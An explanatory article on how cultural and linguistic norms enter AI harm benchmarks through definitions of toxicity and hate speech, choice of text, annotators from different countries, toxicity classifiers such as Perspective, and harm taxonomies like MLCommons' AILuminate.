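# How cultural and linguistic norms enter harm benchmarks: definitions, annotators, news text and toxicity classifiers

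## What is a harm benchmark, and where can cultural norms enter it?

A harm benchmark is a fixed set of texts and a method for scoring. Researchers and companies use it to measure how often a language model produces harmful text, or how well a moderation system detects such text. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue the text it receives; ChatGPT runs on one. The harms range from insults and threats to stereotypes and false information. The result is often a single number, which makes models easy to compare.

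Building a harm benchmark requires deciding what counts as harmful. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) call safety benchmarks normative because they contain a judgement about a model's potential to do harm, whereas ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model performs. Such judgements differ between communities. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), working at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that definitions of harm tend to carry cultural norms implicitly, and that these norms enter at several points as people build a benchmark.

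### How people build one

The work usually goes roughly like this:

1. The designers define the harm. A common choice is toxicity, the umbrella term for rude, abusive or hateful text.
2. They collect text from the web, social media or news comments, or they write it themselves.
3. Annotators, people who read each text and label it, mark which texts are harmful.
4. The designers train a toxicity classifier on the labels, or borrow one that somebody else trained. The classifier is a model that gives new text a score, typically between 0 and 1.
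5. They choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic.
6. They run language models through the test and report a result, such as the share of outputs above the threshold.

Not every benchmark has all six steps. In some, people grade the model's answers directly, and in others the designers compare the probabilities the model assigns to two versions of a sentence.

RealToxicityPrompts, published by Gehman and colleagues in 2020, is a well-known benchmark that uses an existing classifier. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. A language model continues the first half, and Perspective, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the continuation. The model gets 25 tries per prompt, and the reported results are the highest score and the chance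 that at least one continuation scores above 0.5. The human judgement in this test comes from the people who labelled Perspective's training comments years earlier for another purpose.

With 25 tries, a small quirk in how the classifier scores toxicity can produce a large number in the published result. Suppose a model never writes anything harmful, but the classifier wrongly scores 3% of its continuations above 0.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 25 tries is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%.

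### One sentence through all the steps

Rauh and colleagues give the example "They should all be killed." Alone, the sentence looks like a call for murder, but after "I launched experiments with a bug in them", it is a programmer's remark about stopping faulty software.

Cultural norms can first enter a benchmark through its definition of harm. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways of understanding hate speech: speech that promotes violence, and speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable social groups. If "they" are members of parliament, the sentence meets the first definition but probably not the second. Perspective instead defines a comment as toxic if it is likely to make people leave a discussion, which depends on who is in the discussion.

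Cultural norms can enter next through the choice of text. A dataset of single sentences includes the mention of killing but leaves out the context showing that it refers to faulty experiments. The source also matters, because the same five words are probably about software on a programmers' mailing list and about people in the comments under a crime report.

Annotators may then read the sentence differently. Many software engineers will recognise "kill" as the usual word for stopping a program, while someone from another trade, or someone who has heard the sentence said about their own people, may see a threat. The instructions can also affect the label. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, whereas its annotation scheme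 accepted either one. An annotator who finds the sentence alarming but not rude would label it differently under the two versions. If three of five annotators label the sentence toxic and the designers take a majority vote, it enters the data as toxic, with no record that two annotators disagreed.

A classifier then learns from the labels. Perspective scores each text without information about the speaker, the target or the surrounding conversation, so identical words get identical scores wherever they come from. Scores also depend on the version of the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts with a later version of Perspective, around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number of toxic prompts.

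Suppose the sentence scores 0.6. It is toxic with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.7. No threshold is obviously right, because the score has no direct real-world meaning, such as the percentage of readers who would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that no real body of text resembles this mix. Researchers have picked thresholds study by study, often without recording why.

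Finally, the sentence goes into the total, usually as one failure, the same as a real death threat. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

### Concept, construct, operationalisation

Researchers who study benchmarks have borrowed social scientists' names for the stages at which these choices happen. A *concept* is the broad and often contested idea, such as toxicity or hate speech in everyday use. A *construct* is one explicit version of that idea, narrow enough to measure. *Operationalisation* turns the construct into a procedure, with annotators, guidelines, a classifier and a rule for adding up the results.

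In *Position*, a longer version of their argument, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) use the example of text that demeans social groups. The concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To get a construct, the designers might pick three groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The measurement is how often those patterns occur in a model's output. To operationalise this, the designers still have to decide who counts them. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be demeaned, and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) are probably the cheapest.

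Designers tend to skip the middle stage. Wallach and colleagues (2024) give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Both go almost directly from a high-level definition to a task for crowdworkers, who must then rely on their own understandings of a stereotype, which may contradict each other. The norms of whoever takes the job therefore enter the benchmark directly, without anyone having chosen them. An explicit construct does not remove the problem, since its list of patterns also reflects somebody's view, but it lets outsiders see that view and object to it.

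*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, defines *construct validity* as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. Wallach and colleagues stress that an instrument that is valid enough in one context may not be in another, so users have to check its validity again in each new context. Evidence that a classifier works on English news comments is therefore weak evidence that it works on Swahili chat messages. Even with a good instrument, halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm, as Yu and colleagues put it.

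### Two ways of being wrong

A system that judges text can make two kinds of error. *Over-flagging* means marking harmless text as harmful (a false positive), as with the programmer's sentence above. *Missed harm* means passing harmful text as harmless (a false negative). Perspective has done both, for example by flagging slurs that a group has reclaimed and by missing hate that readers can recognise only with background knowledge.

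Over-flagging and missed harm affect different people. On a discussion site, over-flagging silences the person who wrote the comment, while missed harm leaves the target of a harmful comment exposed. When the classifier is used to score a language model, over-flagging makes the model look more harmful than it is, and missed harm makes it look safer.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. If 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful, a classifier that misses 50 of them and wrongly flags nothing is 95% accurate. So is one that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 50 harmless texts for deletion. The figure also doesn't show whether those 50 texts all come from speakers of one dialect. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text reduces misses but increases wrongful flags, and raising it does the opposite.

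Benchmark designers have not always given equal attention to over-flagging and missed harm. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, ask for "symmetric evaluation of false positives", meaning that a benchmark should check for over-flagging as seriously as for missed harm. This matters for cultural norms because a mismatch between the annotators' norms and the speakers' norms can produce either error. An outsider may mistake a friendly insult for abuse or fail to notice a local slur.

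### The argument of Rauh and colleagues

Rauh and colleagues proposed six characteristics that benchmark designers should consider, and they discuss culture under the one they call context. Besides the initial definition, they name three ways that cultural norms enter a benchmark: the values of annotators, the source of the text (such as news), and the use of ready-made classifiers. They add that some data may be missing altogether, because factors such as internet access make them hard to collect in some parts of the world.

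A ready-made classifier combines the other two routes, because its output depends on both its training text and the reactions of the people who labelled that text. Those who use one usually can't inspect either. Other annotators can relabel the text in a dataset, but relabelling can't make up for text that nobody collected.

Cultural norms can also enter when designers write their own test items, since the items are likely to reflect the designers' assumptions, as Rauh and colleagues also observe. For example, WinoBias, a test of gender bias, uses statistics from the US Department of Labor to decide which pairings of gender and occupation count as stereotypical. This is reasonable for the United States but may be wrong for a country where most doctors are women. BBQ, a question-answering test, handles this more openly by linking each bias it tests to an outside source, so readers can at least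 see where the supposed stereotype comes from.

The paper's passage on cultural norms is only a few sentences long, and the paper contains no experiment in which people from different places label the same text. The argument rests on a close reading of existing benchmarks and of Perspective. This is enough to show that norms can enter by these routes, but not how many labels they change, which could be very few even if norms enter at every step.

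All 17 of the existing benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues mapped were in English. This is partly because they looked for tests that developers had used on GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, three large English models of the time, or could easily adapt to such models. They also say that their list is not exhaustive. But in a broader review of nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) also found a large and growing gap between English and all other languages. Even languages with plenty of digital text got very little attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English by itself. Work on English often failed to document its language properly.

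Rauh and colleagues suggested that other languages are hard because toxicity classifiers do not work well in all of them, norms and design assumptions may not carry over, and common annotation platforms may have too few qualified native speakers.

Harm benchmarks no longer exist only in English. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them safety benchmarks, including tests that cover 17, 28 and 30 languages. Most harm benchmarks began in English, however, and their makers extended them mainly by translation. Only 8 of the 37 consist entirely of native-authored text, meaning text that speakers of a language wrote in that language. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few labelled datasets. Translation leaves the list of harms unchanged. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which has separate harm categories for each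 country, points out that earlier translated benchmarks inherit the harm structure of their English source.

### What "culture" means in this research

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies define culture only at a high level, if at all, and in effect let their datasets stand in for it. Researchers record something easier to collect, usually language. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 378 papers on culture and language technology, found that 72.8% used language as the main proxy for culture, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used something else. The choice of groups is also narrow. Among the papers that used language and covered at most ten groups, over half included English and about a third included Chinese.

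For *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) read the limitations sections of 57 papers. In about 37% of them, researchers criticised their own choice of proxy, either as too limited to represent culture or as too coarse to capture differences within a group. Nationality was a common choice in that sample, at 36%, but national boundaries are political, and the people inside them do not share one culture. Language labels have a similar weakness, since "English" or "Arabic" usually means the standard variety and leaves out dialects.

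Whether the programmer's sentence "They should all be killed" sounds like a threat depends largely on whether the reader works with software. An engineer in Lagos may well agree with an engineer in Toronto while both disagree with their neighbours. A study that used country as a proxy for culture would find little difference on this sentence, even though the annotators disagreed about it. Such a study could also mistake other differences for cultural ones. If the annotators from one country happen to be younger or more urban than those from another, a gap between the two groups may look like a difference in national culture when it comes partly from age or city life.

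## Whose idea of harm does the definition express?

Perspective's definition of toxicity grew out of a meeting between Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team that built the classifier, and women targeted by Gamergate. Gamergate was a wave of online harassment, starting in 2014, against women in and around the video game industry. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project's central idea to what the team heard there about relentless attempts to silence these women. The team concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves or makes them give up on conversations. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides about the project, Vasserman gives its mission as "Protect voices in conversation".

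Jigsaw was therefore worried about losing participants, which is why the definition mentions people leaving. Unlike a list of banned words or protected groups, this definition can in principle fit any community. A comment that drives people out of a Korean forum would count as toxic there even if nobody on an American forum minded it. In practice, Perspective gives a text the same score everywhere, so some people's guess about who would leave is applied to every community.

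Jigsaw described toxic language as "broad and global", but its evidence was American. It cited a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed. The finding is relevant, but it concerns harassment, which is narrower than rudeness, and it doesn't show whether people elsewhere hold back from posting for the same reasons. Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw expected to adapt its tools to many kinds of websites, even though tone and vocabulary can differ radically between comment sections. Some experts thought the team was underestimating the challenge.

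The media scholar Sarah Roberts finds that social media moderation builds American norms and the interests of American firms into its technology, and Rieder and Skop suspect that Perspective may do the same. They support this mainly by examining the project's choices. Two of Perspective's first partners, the New York Times and Wikipedia, described good online conversation as "civil". Civility can protect people with little power from humiliation, but it can also require people with a real grievance to stay polite about it. The word "toxic" does not distinguish trolling from justified outrage. Google also had a commercial reason to care about people leaving discussions. Lucas Dixon, who founded the team, told Rieder and Skop that a healthy internet is good for Google because otherwise everyone could move to closed platforms.

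### "And" for the public, "or" for the annotators

The mismatch between Jigsaw's published definition and its annotation scheme comes down to a few words. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a paper that Vasserman co-wrote, use the familiar published version: rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". The annotation instructions that Rieder and Skop found in Jigsaw's public files instead continue "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Three invented comments show the difference:

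| Comment | Rude? | Likely to make people leave? | Toxic with "and" | Toxic with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old friends trade insults in a game chat | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A calm post argues that women can't do mathematics | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stranger abuses another commenter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions can give very different counts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are rude and 60 are likely to make people leave, including 40 that are both. The published definition requires both properties, so 40 comments are toxic under it, compared with 120 under the annotators' version, which requires only one.

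The "or" matters culturally because it lets rudeness alone meet the definition. What people find rude depends a lot on where they learned their manners. Leaving out an honorific may offend in one language, while another may have no honorifics to leave out. If the definition used "and" instead, an annotator who found a comment rude would also have to judge whether it would drive anyone away.

The wordings also differ on who might leave the discussion. The instructions that Rieder and Skop found refer to "a user", so the annotator has to predict how a stranger would react. Jigsaw's description of the labels it released for a public competition uses "you" and joins the conditions with "and". An annotator in Manila who labels comments from an American newspaper could easily give different answers to the two questions. Hartmann and colleagues' complaint that the labels don't match the published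 definition is therefore fair, though Jigsaw's own documents seem to differ on what it told the annotators.

### Do toxic posts drive people away?

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested the idea. The 742 participants, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at English-speaking adults in the United States, installed a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. Then, for six weeks, it hid from about half of them every post, comment and reply on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with a toxicity score above 0.3. The scores for English text came from Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on labelled comments released by Jigsaw. The extension left no visible gaps, and the recruitment material never mentioned toxicity.

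Participants whose feeds had fewer toxic posts spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook, a fall of 9%, and an index of engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If toxic posts drive people away, these participants should have stayed longer on the sites where the extension hid them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that the labels' own definition would suggest the opposite.

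This is good evidence against the general claim that text a classifier labels toxic makes readers leave. But the overall effect is small, and it is an average over people who were mostly bystanders. The women Jigsaw met had been targeted personally, and a result about bystanders can't show that targets stay. Selection is also a problem, because anyone whom abuse had already driven off Twitter would not have seen the advertisements. And people can spend more time reading a thread while being less willing to post in it, which is closer to what the Pew figure describes.

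The experiment also doesn't show that toxic posts do no harm. People may hate a post and still be unable to resist the argument under it. In the survey experiment, there were signs that participants wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount they wanted, and they found a profane post more entertaining than a similar clean one. Perspective's toxicity score puts both kinds of post on one scale.

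Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same text repels some readers and engages others, so a definition that assumes one effect mistakes readers' reactions for a property of the text. They also cite observational studies which found that hostility towards the other side was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic Twitter conversations had larger reply trees.

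A little evidence comes from outside the United States. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced personalised feeds with random posts on a platform with Hindi-language users. It found that some users had in effect trained the algorithm to send them large amounts of toxic material. Users with the greatest interest in such posts shared 34% fewer of them once their feeds became random. Time online also fell, but this is weak evidence about toxicity, because a random feed is worse in many other ways.

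*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jigsaw helped to fund, further complicates the premise. The study tracked 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit and, for some of them, hid posts that Perspective scored above 0.33. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding a similar share of non-toxic posts at random had no such effect. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers than from big accounts. One plausible reading is that some of what Perspective scores as toxic is how people's friends and acquaintances talk, and that removing it leaves them feeling cut off. The study does not show that abuse benefits the people it targets.

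A toxicity score in a harm benchmark is therefore more like a prediction of how many of the original annotators would have called the text rude or off-putting, and a poor guide to whether anyone would leave the discussion.

### What hate speech definitions have in common

Hate speech is easier than toxicity to compare across borders, because many countries have laws on it. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from more than 100 cultures and five kinds of source in a dataset named HateDefCon. They broke each definition into components, which fall under three headings: target, intent and act. Three annotators then marked which components each definition contained. Their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

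| Source | Definitions | Five most frequent components |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 116 | Race, religion, hate, nationality, ethnicity |
| Wikipedia | 49 | Religion, gender, sexual orientation, race, disability |
| Research papers | 29 | Gender, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity, race |
| Dictionaries | 21 | Attack, gender, sexual orientation, religion, hate |
| Platform policies | 278 | Disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race |

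The definitions share a core idea of hostility towards people because of a group they belong to, most often a religious, racial, ethnic or national one. Age and sex appear less often. Gender and sexual orientation are among the most common components of definitions in research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, but not in laws. A benchmark designer who takes a definition from a research paper may therefore protect groups that the law in the speakers' country does not mention. This is a choice about norms, even if many people would approve of it.

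The agreement is weaker than it looks, because many of the definitions are copies. The 278 platform policies, 56% of the dataset, come from just nine companies, each of which publishes the same text in many languages. Wikipedia articles often rely on the Cambridge Dictionary. Seventeen of the research papers took their definition from another paper, a law or a platform. Laws are the only source tied consistently to particular countries, but Korre and colleagues left out countries whose legal texts they could not get, including Nigeria, the Philippines and South Korea.

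Korre and colleagues' best example is a dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic. Mulki and colleagues made it in 2019 to give attention to a neglected variety of Arabic, but took their definition of hate speech from the *Encyclopedia of the American Constitution*. It covers communication that disparages people for characteristics such as race, gender, sexual orientation or religion. Korre and colleagues compared this definition with the laws of Syria, Jordan and Israel, three countries where people speak Levantine Arabic. None of the three laws mentions gender or sexual orientation.

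The laws also differ from the American definition in what they treat as the harm. The Syrian article punishes speech that stirs up "sectarian or racial strife" or turns sects against each other, and Jordan has a very similar article in a section on crimes against national unity. In both, the main harm is to peace between communities, while in the American definition it is to the person or group being disparaged. A tweet that insults a gay man could therefore be hate speech under the American definition but fall outside both articles, while one that calls on a sect to arm itself against another might break both laws without disparaging anyone.

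HateDefCon's coding hides some of this. Annotators marked a component only if the word or a derivative appeared, so "harm" and "hurt" count as different components. This kept the coding consistent, but it means that Syria's law is coded as having race as its only target, although the text also says "sectarian". Component counts give a decent first overview of the definitions, but one has to read the laws to know what they forbid.

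Korre and colleagues also checked whether the choice of definition changes labels. They gave the language model Llama 3 one definition at a time and asked it to classify 500 English posts from the social network Gab. Human annotators had marked half of the posts as hateful. The model's answers under the American definition and the Israeli law differed on 136 posts, or 27%. Its answers under the Israeli and Syrian laws differed on only 22 posts.

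Changing one paragraph had a large effect, but the model did not apply the definitions very logically. The American definition covers the most groups, yet the model found far fewer hateful posts with it than with any of the three laws. Korre and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on what they learned in training than on the definition they are given. Because the posts were in English, the test doesn't show how well any of the definitions suits Arabic speakers.

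### How lists of harms reach other countries

Broader safety benchmarks usually start from a harm taxonomy, a list of the categories of harm that the benchmark recognises. An influential one comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks. Its AILuminate benchmark has twelve categories in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
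- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, intellectual property and privacy.
- Contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice.

Several categories on this list can't be applied without choosing a country's law, even though none of them looks peculiarly American. For example, a true statement can be defamatory in Japan but not in the United States. A model that helps a user publish a damaging truth about a neighbour could therefore fail under Japanese law and pass under American law in the same category.

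New language versions have come slowly. In December 2024, AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported plans to add French, Chinese and Hindi in 2025. MLCommons released the French version early that year and promised the other two by the end of it. In May, MLCommons (2025) announced a proof of concept for Chinese and a partnership with NASSCOM, an Indian trade association, to develop India-specific benchmarks in Hindi. The current AILuminate page has public results for English and French only. It lists Hindi as in development and Chinese as both covered and in development.

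Other developers have taken the list to more languages than MLCommons has. *PolyGuard* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses the MLCommons categories for a guard model that works in 17 languages. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether prompts or answers are safe. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a similar effort by a group of government AI safety institutes, in which experts translated or validated questions from three existing benchmarks in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The questions covered risks such as privacy, crime and intellectual property.

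Researchers need to use the same list of harm categories in every language to tell whether a model is less safe in Kiswahili than in English. But a test based on one list can only find harms that the original list includes.

CultureGuard, which Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2025, adapts the culturally specific details of an English safety dataset before translating it into other languages. For India, a request for somebody's US social security number becomes a request for their Aadhaar number, the identity number that most Indian residents have. This is an improvement, since a model might refuse requests for the American number more reliably than requests for the Indian one. But the harm is still a breach of privacy, and the categories are still those of the English dataset.

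*SafetyBench* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, builds on an earlier Chinese list of safety topics. Zhang and colleagues dropped one of them, "Sensitive Topics", because the right answers to political questions might differ between the two languages. This makes the Chinese and English scores easier to compare, but it leaves out the subject on which the norms probably differ most. Similar scores in the two languages are therefore partly a result of this omission.

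By contrast, *FLAMES* (Huang et al., 2024), a benchmark written in Chinese, has a morality dimension that includes specifically Chinese values such as harmony, alongside familiar dimensions such as fairness, safety and data protection. An answer that encourages a user to confront his family might lose marks on this benchmark but be seen as healthy frankness elsewhere. A local list of values is still no more neutral than an imported one, because somebody in China decided what harmony requires and other Chinese people may disagree.

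One criterion in Mustafa and Wu's review is the origin of a benchmark's harm categories. A benchmark scores 0 if it applies a Western taxonomy everywhere and 2 if it derives its categories locally, as the Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety does in part. They describe the taxonomies behind most multilingual benchmarks as products of Western regulation and policy. That description fits the MLCommons list, but "Western" is a loose label, because American and German law differ sharply on hate speech.

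MLCommons now accepts much of this criticism. According to its *Expanding AILuminate*, the twelve categories are "being adapted, not merely translated" for each region in a new benchmark of text and images. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) explains that partners in each region decide what an acceptable answer is, within a shared framework. By March 2026 the partners had written more than 7,000 prompts in four places.

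One prompt, from Singapore, asks whether to give a clock to a Chinese colleague who is retiring. A good answer warns the user that the Chinese for "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for sending someone off at a funeral. Such a gift doesn't clearly fit any of the twelve hazards. It isn't hateful or criminal, and it doesn't violate anyone's privacy. Rewording the categories would not be enough to include it. MLCommons would need a new category, perhaps for unintentional offence, and would then have to decide whether a safety test should cover social blunders at all.

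### Is most harm the same everywhere?

One could argue that these differences are exaggerated. People everywhere object to child abuse, threats and incitement to murder, and although they may describe and rank these harms differently, the list would need little change. HateDefCon gives this argument some support, since definitions from very different sources share a core. The MLCommons list also supports it, at least for its physical hazards, since it is hard to think of a society that would want a chatbot to help with a nerve agent.

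The best-known evidence on how people rank harms comes from *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), for which Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, so people considered a few harms far more serious than the rest. But the ranking of harms varied significantly between countries. Jiang and colleagues concluded that platforms should not use a single set of moderation priorities for all their users.

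The survey supports the claim that ranking varies, but it can't show whether the list is universal, because participants judged harms that the researchers had chosen. Someone who worries most about insults to the dead, for example, can report that only if the questionnaire has a place for it.

Ranking also matters once a benchmark has a cut-off. Suppose people in two countries agree that ten kinds of text are all harmful to some degree, but order them differently. A designer who counts the worst five as failures will get two different lists from the two countries' rankings. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks report only pass or fail. In those benchmarks, a difference of degree between countries becomes a disagreement about what is harmful.

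Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) give a rough idea of the size of the problem. About 10% of items in the safety datasets they examined were culturally sensitive, meaning that annotators who did not represent enough cultures would be likely to misclassify them as safe. This particular risk seems low for the other 90%, which supports the universalists. But the datasets contain only items that somebody already thought worth testing, so they may have left out prompts like the one about the clock. A tenth of the items is also enough to change a result, since AILuminate gives its top grade only to systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

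The reply is therefore strongest for serious physical harms and weakest for toxicity, whose definition depends on manners and on who feels welcome in a discussion. A designer could reasonably use the same list for weapons and child abuse in every language and let local people define rudeness, insult and sectarian provocation.

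## Do annotators from different countries label the same text differently?

Annotators from different countries do label the same text differently, but country has a smaller effect than you would expect from the best-known figures. In the main experiment on hate speech, the majority labels of two countries differed on about 21% of posts on average, while those of two mixed groups of people drawn at random differed on about 19%. An annotator's country modestly affects how most texts are labeled, but it makes a very large difference for a few. How far this distorts a benchmark depends on who the annotators are and how the designers combine their votes.

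### Earlier studies in the United States

Researchers first looked for differences between annotators within one country. In 2019, Sap and colleagues had annotators label tweets in African American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive than those who saw only the text. Since the wording was the same, the difference came from what annotators assumed about the writer. In 2022, another study led by Sap found that labels also varied with annotators' beliefs. More conservative annotators were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

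Goyal and colleagues compared three pools of young American annotators: African American, LGBTQ, and neither. Each pool rated each of 25,500 comments five times. The comments came from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites. On average the pools hardly differed. The odds that someone in the "neither" pool would rate a comment as toxic were 0.957 times the odds in the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ reliably from the odds in the African American pool. The gap was widest for threats, where the "neither" pool's odds were 0.714 times the African American pool's.

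On about 12% of comments, however, the mean toxicity ratings of two pools were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. These disagreements went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the averages. About 71% of the disputed comments mentioned one of the identities in the study, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. One commenter wrote sarcastically that a man was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All the annotators in the "neither" pool called this toxic, but none of the African American annotators did, presumably because they read it as a complaint about a double standard.

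### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) studied this question across countries in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, using CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Of these, 980 came from an older, mostly American dataset of posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. The other 600 came from Reddit and from comments under news channels' YouTube videos, with 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. To find these 600, the team asked local people which groups attract hatred in their country and what hateful words people use for those groups.

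Five annotators from each of these countries and from the United States labelled every post as hate or not hate, and the majority vote became the country's label. All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of posts. One country's label differed from the other four on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18% split three to two. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% of posts for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

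Some of the splits are easy to understand. Most annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa called an Australian post containing a slur for Aboriginal people hateful, but most in Singapore and the United States did not, perhaps because they didn't know the word. Another post, from Singapore, complains that Malays act "holier than thou". Australians and Britons labelled it as hate, but Singaporeans, who live alongside Malays, did not. A benchmark that used only American labels would miss the harm in the Australian post, while one that used only British labels would over-flag the Singaporean post by local standards.

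Any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts, so Lee and colleagues measured how often random groups agree. They mixed the 25 labels for each post, drew two random groups of five and compared their majority labels, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, against 78.8% for the average pair of countries. So about 19 of the 21 percentage points of disagreement between an average pair of countries would exist even if country made no difference. Singapore and South Africa agreed about 7 points less often than random groups, a gap of more than eight standard deviations, which is far too large to be chance. Australian and British labels matched each other more often than those of random groups.

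Annotators also tended to disagree more when their countries were further apart in cultural distance, an index of how much the norms of two countries differ. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.66, though it is based on only ten pairs of countries.

Singapore may be the outlier partly for reasons other than culture. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. They acknowledge that platforms attract different kinds of people, so some of Singapore's apparent difference could come from who uses Tictag. The Singaporean annotators also agreed with each other the least, which makes their majority vote noisier and therefore more likely to differ from those of other countries.

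To find out why annotators from different countries disagreed, two members of the team read 400 of the disputed posts and classified the likely reasons. Sarcasm was the most common, followed by annotators' own opinions on divisive topics, swearing, and posts too incomplete to understand. Opinions mattered more for the 600 local posts, probably because many were comments on news videos. These reasons are the two readers' judgement, since nobody asked the annotators. They still suggest that many disputes are about what the writer meant, which a better definition of hate speech would not settle.

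### Twenty-one countries and their moral values

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers much more of the world. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions, and asked each person to rate the offensiveness of 40 of 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale. The comments came from two datasets that Jigsaw had released, one of them the archive of news comments that Goyal and colleagues also used. At least three people from every region rated each comment. All the participants said they read and wrote English well, which makes them unusual in many of the countries.

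In a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), the team reported average ratings by region on a scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). The average was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and regional differences remained when the team controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. But the largest gap between regional averages was only 0.4 points, while ratings within a region had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5.

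Scores can also differ within a region. Annotators in China gave an average score below 0.6, well below the average for the whole Sinosphere. Two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, an unusually high share, so the low scores may partly reflect age. The overall regional differences remained when the team excluded China.

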